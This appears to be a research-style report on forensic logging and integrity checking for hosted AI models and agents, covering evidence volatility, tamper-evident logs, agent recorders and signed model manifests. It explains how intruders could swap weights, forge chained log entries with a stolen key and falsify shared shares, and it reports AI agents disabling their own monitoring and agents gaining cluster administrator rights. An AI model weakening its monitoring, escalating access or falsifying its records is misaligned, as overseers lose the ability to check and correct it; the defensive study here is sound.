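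Identifiers are more reliable than timestamps. If the record of each answer includes a digest of the prompt and weights that produced it, the investigator can link the answer to the edit without relying on clocks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a stronger link that outsiders could verify, which would tie an observed output to the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context. They call this "model version attestation" and consider it a missing capability. Regulators currently have to accept the version name that the provider reports in most cases.

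Correlation also works poorly if the change has no visible effect at first. An altered prompt that favours the supplier only for one customer, or only after a certain phrase, might not noticeably shift the answers. The investigator would then have to start from the changes instead, listing every one and checking it against the approvals.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the evidence that will vanish soonest, starting with the contents of memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from most to least volatile:

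1. **Accelerator memory**, the working memory of the AI chips. New requests overwrite the intermediate calculations in it, and recovery usually requires tools installed before the incident.
2. **The assembled context.** It usually vanishes with the request unless the serving software logs it.
3. **Network traffic and tool calls in transit.** Investigators can recover these only if a capture was already running.
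4. **The memory of the host machine**, including the state of the serving and agent software. Existing tools can copy it but have trouble interpreting the AI software's data.
5. **Serving logs.** These are usually easy to recover if logging was on.
6. **The retrieval store.** A copy shows it only at one moment, and the live version keeps changing.
7. **Agent memory and stored records of tool calls.** These exist where the agent's software keeps them.
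8. **Weights and checkpoints** (versions of the model saved during training). They are stable, but only their holder can examine them.
9. **Training data and the history of how the model was made.** These are the most stable, and usually stay with the original developer.

The practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a "volatility reachability inversion", in which the evidence near the bottom of the list can often best explain an incident, but the party first harmed often cannot reach it. In their invented case of the financial firm, only the model's provider could examine the poisoned training examples. Such a firm may also lack the evidence at the top of the list, unless someone arranged in advance to capture it.

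The order needs correcting for a suspected subversion because the weights that produce the answers are in accelerator memory and, unlike the stored copy, disappear when the server stops. An intruder could load altered weights, put the original file back and wait for the next restart to remove the evidence. The file on disk would then match the released one. A response team should therefore try to copy or hash the loaded weights before restarting a suspect server. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations.

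### Which records can investigators analyse?

A record is useful only if someone can interpret it. FALC, the catalogue by Staeves and colleagues, groups the traces of an AI system into seven stages: governance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration, deployment and use. The stages have no fixed order, because developers often revisit or skip some. For each forensic question, Staeves and colleagues judged which traces could help and whether methods exist to analyse them.

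| Question | Main traces | Methods of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Deployment pipeline, packaged software | Established |
| When did abnormal behaviour begin? | Test and audit results, user feedback, backups, version history | Established |
| What actions did the AI system take? | Outputs, tool records, logs, databases | Established |
| Did someone modify the training data? | Raw and prepared data, processing pipeline | Existing methods need adapting |
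| Where did someone deploy the software? | Packages, pipelines, hosting agreements | Existing methods need adapting |
| What did a change to the training settings do? | Settings, training measurements, checkpoints, final model | New methods needed |
| Which user input led to a particular action? | Inputs, outputs, tool records, logs | New methods needed |
| What is the model for, and what can it do? | Final model, checkpoints, code | New methods needed |

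Linking an AI system's actions to the user's input is hardest when the system is an agent. A tool record can show that an agent made a payment, but there is no established way to show which text in its context caused the payment. Even with a complete log, an investigator may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent acted on the user's instruction or on one that an attacker hid in a retrieved document.

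Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators should begin with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and often examine the model itself only as a last resort. That order makes sense for explaining why a model behaves as it does. But an investigator looking into a possible swap should not leave the weights file until last, because comparing it with a trusted digest can be done immediately and requires no understanding of the model.

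Some of the ratings seem generous. Old test results can show when abnormal behaviour began only if the tests provoked it, and most tests would miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Staeves and colleagues also argue that collecting traces requires no fundamentally new techniques, because AI systems are programs and leave traces in the same places as other programs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun are less optimistic, at least about accelerator memory, which is not among FALC's traces of deployment and use.

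Staeves and colleagues tested the catalogue on one real case, the US investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Many of the 30 traces they identified in the public files were company policies, such as those on drivers' phones and fatigue. The case shows that investigators can apply FALC, but it does not show that FALC is complete for a hosted language model or that it helps catch an intruder.

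### Short-lived machines and the cost of storage

Cloud providers constantly create and delete virtual machines as demand changes, and any log stored only on a machine disappears with it. Weir and colleagues point out that an intruder can exploit this by stealing data from a virtual machine and then resetting it. So each machine has to send its log entries elsewhere as soon as it writes them, and the provider has to keep a separate list of which machines existed, when they ran and what software image they started from. The provider can also copy the disk and memory of any machine under suspicion before its routine deletion.

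The right retention period depends on how late an intrusion might come to light. Storage costs grow in proportion:

storage = requests per day × bytes per request × days kept

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and the context and answer together average 20,000 bytes, or roughly 5,000 tokens. That is 200 gigabytes of text a day, or 36 terabytes over 180 days. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all 36 terabytes costs about $720 a month.

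Agents use much longer contexts. At 400,000 bytes per request, the same service would need 720 terabytes and pay $14,400 a month. An agent often resends most of its context at every step, so storing each piece only once would reduce the total. If the provider kept only 500 bytes per request, enough for the time, account, server, settings and a few digests, 180 days of records would need 0.9 terabytes and cost $18 a month.

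These inputs are assumptions, and the totals leave out backups and the larger expense of searching the records. Still, the totals suggest that a provider could keep entries about deployments, configuration and administrator access for years, because they are few and small. It could delete the full text of requests much sooner, and suspend deletion whenever an alert comes in.

### Privacy and zero retention

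Privacy may be a greater obstacle to logging than cost. Prompts can contain medical details, legal advice or trade secrets, and a large store of them is a target for intruders. Pirch and colleagues recommend logging selectively and controlling who can read the logs. Some providers go further and promise zero retention, which means they do not keep prompts or answers after serving a request.

A provider can keep such a promise and still record weight storage, builds, model loading and administrator access, since these records need not contain any customer's text. With them, it can establish that an altered model ran between two dates. If it also keeps a minimal request log, it can identify which accounts received the model's answers. But it could not find out what the model told them, or whether anyone had sent a phrase that triggers a backdoor. Prime Intellect was in this position when it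 had to ask customers to review their own outputs.

One compromise is to keep a message authentication code for each prompt and answer and discard the text. If a customer later produced a copy of a suspicious answer, the provider could recompute the code and confirm that its service had given that answer at that time. A plain hash would be less private because it uses no secret key, so anyone who obtained the log could guess short prompts, hash them and look for matches. Investigators could not use the codes to recover text that nobody kept, and the provider would still have to check that its contracts and privacy law allow it to store them.

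Staeves and colleagues note that users' devices can hold chat histories and cached data, and that usage and billing records may be the only evidence left when the model is inaccessible. A customer with a zero-retention contract should therefore consider storing its own transcripts, along with the time and the reported model version.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Several articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to these records, mainly for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise them, Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and reconstruct how the system functioned. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to tell the provider and the authorities if they identify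 a serious incident. The Act's original 2024 text required both providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months.

None of these three articles applies yet. The EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which says that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and only one of the awaited standards for high-risk systems had appeared. The amended *Article 113* now sets two starting dates for this part of the Act:

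- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different part of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendments do not change the dates of duties they do not mention. Article 73 therefore appears to be in force. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum compiled *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

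Once it takes full effect, Article 73 will leave little time for forensic work. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline 14 days after it cut off the agents and still had open questions. The Act does allow the first report to be incomplete.

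Article 73 also requires an investigating provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement covers investigations and does not mention repairs, but it might well apply to a team that wipes servers while looking for an intruder. A provider that plans to rebuild quickly should therefore also be ready to notify the authorities quickly.

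These rules concern harm rather than integrity itself. A provider could probably satisfy Article 12 with good logs of requests and outputs, yet have no record of who replaced a weights file. Article 73 would not require anyone to report a subversion that caused none of the harms listed in the Act.

### Checking a design with NIST SP 800-201

Customers that want such records sooner can ask for them in their contracts. Herman and colleagues name missing contract terms as one of the obstacles to cloud forensics, and they wrote their reference architecture, NIST SP 800-201, partly for customers choosing a provider. The architecture offers a way to find where a cloud design would hinder an investigation, but it has no ready-made list of events to log.

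The method pairs each of 62 known obstacles with each of 347 functions of a cloud system, such as authorisation or digital signatures, for a total of 21,514 pairs. For each pair, the user asks whether overcoming the obstacle would make it easier to investigate that function. The working group behind the document answered yes or no for every pair and deliberately kept the number of yeses down. Better training for investigators, for example, would help with almost everything, so the group did not mark it as a yes for most technical functions.

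The functions come from a general cloud design by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and do not cover AI models. But users may add their own functions, so an AI provider could add rows for weight storage, model loading and system prompts. In the model loading row, the provider would mark "yes" for unsynchronised timestamps, because they could leave an investigator unsure whether a server loaded a changed file before or after it gave a suspicious answer.

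A yes in the table does not show how serious the problem is, though Herman and colleagues expect to develop ways of measuring this later. The table also does not show whether the remaining records would be enough to rule out subversion. A customer can still use it to decide what to ask before signing, such as whether the provider records every model load, how long it keeps those entries and whether the customer may see them after an incident.

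## Logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

Records are of little use if an intruder could have edited them. Someone who controls a server usually controls its log files too. Most cloud providers therefore copy log entries to a central log server, but Weir and Aßmuth point out that this server then becomes an attractive target. A second log server adds protection against breakdowns, but if an intruder alters the logs on one of the two, the provider may be unable to tell which version is correct.

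In a tamper-evident log, a later check will detect any alteration or deletion. Detecting changes is a more realistic aim than preventing them, because a person with full control of a disk can change anything on it.

### Chaining the entries

In the scheme that Weir and Aßmuth propose, each node (a machine in the provider's cloud) has a secret key *K* and starts through a secure boot process. For every event, the node computes a MAC tag:

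t_i = MAC_K(m_i, t_(i−1), a_i)

Here m_i is the text of the entry with its timestamp, t_(i−1) is the tag of the previous entry, and a_i is a list of other nodes that will each store a piece of the entry.

Each entry's tag depends on the tag before it, so the entries form a chain. If an intruder without the key edits entry 2, its tag no longer matches its text. If the intruder deletes entry 2, the check fails at entry 3, because the node computed entry 3's tag from the deleted one. Swapping two entries also makes the check fail.

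*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a similar chain for AI agents, using ten-entry logs and five kinds of tampering. In one, the attacker forged the first entry and copied its false tag into the second. The check caught all 500 attempts, as expected mathematically when the attacker doesn't have the key. None of the attacks involved stealing the key or cutting off the end of the log.

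### Splitting each entry among other machines

A chain can reveal that an entry is missing but cannot restore it. Weir and Aßmuth therefore add secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It turns data into *n* shares. Any *k* of them restore the data, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. Weir and Aßmuth suggest *n* = 2*k* − 1, so that restoring an entry takes just over half of its shares.

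Suppose that *k* = 3, *n* = 5 and the entry is so short that the number 42 can represent it. All the arithmetic is modulo the prime *p* = 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The node picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and uses them to build a polynomial whose value at zero is the entry:

q(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

It sends q(1) = 52 to the first storage node, q(2) = 68 to the second and q(3) = 90 to the third. The fourth gets 21, because q(4) is 118 and 118 − 97 = 21. The fifth gets 55.

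Any three points determine a quadratic, so any three nodes can recover the entry. For the first three, the formula is q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), which gives 3·52 − 3·68 + 90 = 42. The first two nodes alone could learn only that the entry equals q(3) − 48, and since q(3) could be any number from 0 to 96, so could the entry.

Real entries need a much larger prime, and each share is about as long as the entry. Counting the copies on the node and the central server, the provider stores roughly seven times as much data as it would with a single copy. At the prices assumed earlier, the minimal request log would cost $126 a month instead of $18. Weir and Aßmuth did not measure the load on machines or the network. They offer the scheme as a source of evidence after a break-in, not as a general monitoring system.

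Sharing an entry across five machines is also less durable than storing a full copy on each. The table compares the two methods for an intruder who has captured some of 100 nodes at random.

| Nodes captured | Split entries that the intruder can erase or read | Full copies that the intruder can erase | Full copies that the intruder can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.0003% | 42% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.02% | 68% |
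| 50 | 50% | 2.8% | 97% |

Full copies are far harder to erase, because an intruder needs all five nodes instead of three. But the intruder can then read the entry after capturing just one node. Splitting entries makes more sense when they contain customers' prompts, though the scheme loses part of this advantage by also sending the central server a readable copy.

### Does an intruder need the whole cloud?

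Weir and colleagues claim that, because each entry goes to different random nodes, an attacker "effectively needs to control the whole Cloud ecosystem to stay hidden".

The figure of 5.3% in the table gives one way to test this. If an intruder holds 20 of 100 nodes, an entry is vulnerable when at least three of its five shares are on captured machines. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the probability is:

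[C(20,3)·C(80,2) + C(20,4)·C(80,1) + C(20,5)] / C(100,5) ≈ 0.053

So an intruder who controls a fifth of the cloud's machines can destroy the shares of about one entry in 19. The intruder would also have to reach the central copy separately. If the break-in left three entries, the chance that all three are vulnerable is about one in 6,600. Erasing an entry also leaves a visible gap in the chain. The claim is roughly right against an intruder who captures machines at random and has no key.

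However, an intruder may be able to target specific nodes instead of choosing at random. Each entry includes the addresses of its five storage nodes, and the central server and the original node both hold the entry in readable form. Someone who wants to destroy an incriminating entry can look up where its shares are and attack three of those nodes. One stolen password may be enough if the same administrators manage all three. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator-level access to a whole cluster at once.

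A more basic weakness is the assumption that the intruder doesn't know the key, *K*. A node tags its events as they happen, so it needs constant access to *K*. Weir and Aßmuth do not explain how the node would hide *K* from an intruder who has taken it over. Keeping *K* in a separate security chip would prevent its theft, but the intruder could still use the chip to tag false entries.

An intruder who has the key can easily forge an entry. For example, the intruder can replace entry 2 with a false text m′_2 and compute t′_2 = MAC_K(m′_2, t_1, a_2), then recompute t_3 from t′_2, t_4 from the new t_3, and so on to the end of the file. Every tag in the local log then passes the check.

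The shares do not necessarily expose the forgery. Suppose the intruder controls the first three storage nodes in the example above and wants the entry to read 50 instead of 42. The intruder can use those nodes' shares to work out the whole polynomial, including the values 21 and 55 on the other two nodes. The intruder then finds another quadratic that passes through those two values but equals 50 at zero, which is 50 + 81x + 81x². Replacing 52, 68 and 90 with 18, 51 and 52 makes all five shares agree on the false entry. Only the tag could then reveal the change, but it does not, because the intruder can compute a valid tag for the false entry.

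The chain still makes old entries hard to rewrite. A false entry has a different tag, so the intruder must also replace every later entry, each stored on its own five nodes, and the central copies. Changing an entry with a thousand others after it requires control of most of the cloud.

But an intruder who has taken over one node can falsify its new log entries without capturing any others. The intruder can make the node write false entries with valid tags and distribute them to honest nodes in the normal way, or make it leave events out. Weir and colleagues' claim therefore holds for history written before the intrusion but fails for everything the captured node writes afterwards. As a partial safeguard, Weir and Aßmuth suggest copying log data "upwards" to the system that runs the virtual machines. An intruder inside a virtual machine would have to break out of it to reach those copies.

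### Keys that protect only the past

If a node uses one key for years, a thief who steals it today can forge entries from any earlier date. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by changing the key all the time. *Even More Practical Secure Logging* gives the usual construction, in which the node replaces its current key with a hash of it:

K_(i+1) = H(K_i)

The node uses key K_i for one entry or one short period, hashes it to produce the next key, and then erases it. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function, so an intruder who captures the node at entry 500 can compute every key after K_500 but cannot recover K_499 or forge the tag on entry 499. An investigator who has kept the first key safe can compute all the others and check the whole log.

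Bellare and Yee (2001) applied this idea to keeping access logs secure despite break-ins. Schneier and Kelsey designed a system for logs on an untrusted machine that also encrypts the entries. An intruder can't read entries made before the break-in or alter them unnoticed. Encryption would be useful to an AI provider whose logs contain customers' prompts.

Erasing a key is hard in the cloud because providers take snapshots of virtual machines and response teams copy the memory of suspicious ones. Each copy may contain a key that the node later erased, and anyone who gets such a copy can forge log entries from the time it was made onward. Backups of logging machines therefore need as much protection as the keys themselves.

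The node also needs to tag log entries immediately, because the ones that describe a break-in are usually the last trustworthy entries it writes. If they sit in a queue even briefly, a fast intruder can change them before the node tags them.

#### When the end of the log is missing

Those final entries are also the easiest to remove. If an intruder takes over at entry 500 and deletes entries 480 to 499, the first 479 still form an unbroken chain, because no surviving tag depends on the missing entries. The intruder can't write a false entry 480, since its key no longer exists, but can leave a log that seems to have stopped at entry 479. This is called truncation, and *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* treats the ability to detect it as part of log security.

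To detect truncation, an investigator needs to know how long the log should be. The node can regularly send its latest entry number and tag to another machine. If that machine received number 495 and the log ends at 479, at least 16 entries are missing. The intruder could still remove entries written since the last report undetected, so more frequent reports give better protection. The regular "still running" entries that reveal when logging was off also help detect truncation, provided that someone elsewhere expects them.

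Even with forward-secure keys, anyone who can check a MAC-protected log with the first key can also rewrite it. This protection is too weak for a customer or regulator who suspects the provider.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the beginning. They store entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets outsiders check a very long log efficiently.

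For a log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h_1 to h_8, then hashes these in pairs, so that h_12 = H(h_1, h_2). It hashes the results in pairs again to get h_1234 and h_5678, then hashes those two together to get a single hash, the root. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root and distributes it, which commits the operator to all eight entries.

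#### Proving that an entry is there

Suppose a customer wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h_4, h_12 and h_5678. The customer hashes the entry to get h_3, combines h_3 with h_4 to get h_34, combines h_12 with h_34 to get h_1234, and combines h_1234 with h_5678 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 was in the log when the operator signed that root. The customer doesn't need to see any other entry.

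Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which presents a design for recording what AI agents do, measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes, in a log of 10,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was present in a log of 80 million events, whereas a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

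#### Proving that the past has not changed

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log, so the operator could still alter an old entry, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that a later version contains every entry from an earlier one, in the same order.

Suppose an outsider kept the root from when the log had four entries, h_1234, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h_5678, and the outsider hashes the two together and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, hashing the old h_1234 with h_5678 would not produce the new root, and the operator could not find a substitute for h_5678 that would. Other lengths can need a few more hashes. For a log that grew from three entries to seven, Crosby and Wallach's method uses five.

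Outsiders can detect a change to the log only if one of them has kept the old root. Crosby and Wallach state that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident. An operator could also keep two different trees, each of them consistent, and show one to customers and the other to the regulator. To catch this, the outsiders have to compare the roots they received, or the operator has to publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one of the auditors is honest and that clients pass on each new root at once.

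For a hosted model, the developer, large customers and a regulator could all act as witnesses. A root is only 32 bytes plus a signature and contains no readable text, so even a provider that promises zero retention could share it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, already applies Merkle trees to billions of certificates. Public logs of signed models can use the same structure.

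Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. The service in the storage example, with 10 million requests a day, averages about 116 a second. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries under agreed rules while proving that no others were deleted. A provider would need this to discard prompts after a month but keep deployment records for years.

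### What a recorder for AI agents costs

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these techniques in a recorder for agents that take thousands of actions. Each entry has eight fields:

- what the agent proposed to do
- which policy checks ran, and their results
- whether a person approved
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which documents and tool outputs the agent had used
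- digests of the agent's code and tools
- which other agent, if any, had asked for the action

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because it may be private and its form varies between models. It chains the entries by hash and gathers every 100 into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the root of each tree together with the result for the previous batch, so a missing batch can be detected. Finally, it publishes this hash on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot later change it, a step called anchoring.

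The measurements separate the cost of each layer, using 10,000 synthetic events:

| Configuration | Median time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

The full system takes about 27 microseconds longer than a plain log for a typical event, which is negligible next to even a tenth-of-a-second tool call. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and signing its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a real deployment would submit the signed hashes in the background. Five recordings of a real coding agent showed a similar pattern, though they had only 38 events in total.

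Anchoring 100,000 events on one of the cheaper blockchains, with one hash per batch of 100, would cost about $2.30 at the assumed fees. A service with 10 million requests a day could use batches of 10,000. It would then publish about 1,000 hashes a day, also for about $2.30, and each batch would cover less than 90 seconds. An intruder who took over the recorder could rewrite unnoticed only the entries since the last published hash.

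Bindschaedler and colleagues also attacked their own log, at ten positions for each type of attack. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion at the end of the log. Adding Merkle trees caught those two as well. When the attacker built a complete alternative history and recomputed every hash, nothing on the operator's own machines revealed it, but the published hashes exposed it every time.

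A timestamping service or an auditor that all parties trust could serve as the witness instead of a blockchain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this would often be cheaper. They argue that a blockchain works for parties who never agreed on whom to trust, but they did not test any alternative. In either case, somebody has to keep the original log entries, since nobody can recover an event from its hash.

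The recorder helps protect privacy by encrypting each entry under its own key, so an investigator who needs three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. However, if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, that key decrypts every entry in the batch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not guarantee a complete log. The recorder protects the events it receives, but if an action bypasses it, the log will omit that action and still pass every check.

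### A perfect log can still omit something

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this limit is unavoidable for a log with a single author. In one possible history, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it sends the same two and a third without permission, which it leaves out of its log. The log, signatures, hash chain and Merkle root are identical in both histories. Any rule for judging the log must therefore give the same result in both, so an auditor cannot safely conclude from the log that every email had permission.

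The same reasoning applies to a claim that no server loaded unapproved weights in November. One genuine record of a server loading a file with the wrong digest would refute it. Supporting it requires a record that would have captured any such load, kept by something the suspected party does not control. If the only record comes from a server the intruder may have controlled, the chance *m* that a subversion left no trace could be close to 1, however good the cryptography.

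*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain detects records that are false when they are written. An agent's harness is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it normally also writes the record of the run. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one working coding harness and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had altered the records after the harness wrote them.

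They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Records can also be incomplete without an attack. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, dropped some of the model's replies from its record in 19 of 28 ordinary runs because it rejected replies in the wrong format without saving them or recording the rejection.

#### Adding a second writer

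Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered a single passage in each of 115 records. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered versions. Another flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records.

Dai and colleagues succeeded with a second record that the harness could not write to. It logged every message between harness and model, every program that ran and every file that changed. They compared the two records in both directions. Anything only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record had been invented or altered. The comparison caught all 28 lies. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it did again find messages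 that SWE-agent had really dropped.

An AI attacker with access to the check's rules got 35 false entries past it by repeating sentences the model had written. A one-line fix stopped this but caused a few false alarms. If the harness gave the model the same false information that it put in its own record, the log of their messages contained it too. Only the separate log of programs exposed the falsehood, by showing that a test had failed when the harness reported that it had passed. The second log also takes up space, at least about 1.1 times as much as the first, and 2.8 times as much in the form Dai and colleagues stored it.

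A provider of hosted models already runs several systems that could serve as second writers. The weight store can log which servers read a file, the network gateway can count requests, and the deployment system can list which version it sent where. If the gateway counted 10,004 requests and the serving log has 10,000, someone should investigate the four missing entries. Zhao recommends naming a second writer in advance for each kind of important action and comparing the records routinely.

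A difference between two records needs further investigation because it can have several causes. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a mail gateway shows four messages from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log has three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Without a further record, the correct verdict is that the cause cannot be determined.

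A customer's own transcripts can also serve as a second record, since the provider cannot edit them. They show what the service returned, but not which weights produced it.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A recorder therefore has to be out of reach of the system it records, whether the threat is an intruder, an employee or the provider's own agent.

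Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an untrusted user of an operating system, whose actions a more privileged program should control. None of the four agents they studied fully followed this principle. In all four, the code that decided which files the agent could open ran with the same privileges as the code that processed its input. An attacker who took over one would probably control the other too, along with any log writer that ran with those privileges.

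Moving the recorder into a more privileged program on the same machine helps protect the log from an ordinary agent. Zhang's system does this by letting only a small core program add to the log. But Zhang's threat model leaves out attackers with full administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the Merkle tree. This matters for a hosted service because the agents at Hugging Face obtained such rights.

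A safer design puts the recorder on separate machines with separate administrators and credentials. The recorded servers should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them. A different account should delete entries when the retention period ends, and no agent that maintains the service should have access to that account. The provider also needs to keep the recorder's credentials out of its general secrets store, so that a theft like the one at OpenAI in July does not expose them.

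The recorder should also capture events on a path that the recorded system cannot avoid, instead of relying on that system to report them. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. For a model server, the equivalent is logging requests at the network gateway and reads at the weight store.

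The people who run the recorder could still tamper with it, so its latest root should go regularly to someone they do not control, such as the model's developer or an outside auditor. Outside copies of the data itself help even more. In Dai and colleagues' test, the model's supplier had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the outside log byte for byte.

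## Signed reference copies and the difference after an intrusion

To compute the difference between a system's state before and after an intrusion, a provider needs a reference copy as well as logs. A reference copy is a stored version of the weights, code and configuration that the provider treats as known to be good.

### File-integrity checking

Administrators have compared machines with reference records since the early 1990s. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford released a program called Tripwire in November 1992, after a series of break-ins in which administrators had struggled to find all the back doors that intruders left behind. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes the procedure. An administrator installs a clean operating system on a machine with no network connection. Tripwire then builds a database containing a hash of each important file, along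 with attributes such as its owner, permissions and size. The administrator moves the database to read-only storage, so that an intruder cannot edit it, and puts the machine into service. Later, Tripwire recomputes the values and reports any added, deleted or changed files.

The hash has to be strong. Kim and Spafford needed 0.42 seconds to find a file with the same 16-bit checksum as a login program, and four hours to match a 32-bit checksum.

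Most files on a working machine change for good reasons, and a report that lists thousands of harmless changes can hide the one that matters. Tripwire therefore lets administrators choose which attributes to watch for each file. Kim and Spafford did not want administrators to automate too much of the approval process, because reviewing a database update matters as much as reviewing an alert. In use, Tripwire detected intruders, system updates that colleagues had made without telling anyone, and at least one failing disk.

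### A manifest for a hosted model

Many machines and several companies must be able to check a model release, so developers usually use a signed manifest, which lists every file with its hash and carries one digital signature over the whole list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against signing the files separately, because an intruder could then combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every signature would still pass.

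A hosted model includes parts that its developer never saw, so one company usually can't sign everything.

| Part | What the manifest should contain | Who can sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards (the files that the weights are split into) | A hash of each file and of each tensor, a named block of weights | Developer |
| Tokenizer and chat template | A hash of each file | Developer |
| Adapter | Its hash and the hash of the base model it modifies | Whoever trained it |
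| Serving image (the packaged serving software) | Its digest | Provider |
| Sampling settings, filters and routing rules | The exact values | Provider |
| System prompt | The full text and version number | Whoever operates the application |

The provider can include the digest of the developer's manifest in its own manifest to link the two. An investigator can then check the weights against the developer's signature and everything else against the provider's.

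#### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

The main standard for such manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature sits in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. OMS works with any model format, and the signer can use a company certificate, an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a service that avoids long-lived signing keys.

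With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. The developer signs the manifest with that key, and Sigstore records the signature and the identity in a public log. A customer hashes the files, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and checks the signature, the identity and the log entry.

Checking the signer's identity is essential, because anyone can sign an altered model under their own name. The verification commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore require the user to name the expected signer.

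#### Adoption

CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle has also built in OMS signing. Both organisations promote the standard, and neither report covers how many users check the signatures. The signing software is still being developed, and by May 2026 *model-signing 1.1.1* could also use keys held in hardware devices.

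*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) is a position paper in favour of signing models. It considers the objections that the tools are too immature and that any workable solution would cost too much, and answers that the websites that distribute models should adopt signing first, without waiting for changes to lower-level software. That would protect a model on its way to a provider. But the provider's copy can change after the download, so CoSAI recommends checking the signature on arrival and again immediately before loading.

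### How long it takes to hash a large model

A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, occupies 810 gigabytes. Hashing all of it at 2 gigabytes a second takes just under seven minutes. A daily check would keep the storage system busy for about 0.5% of the day, and an hourly check for about 11%.

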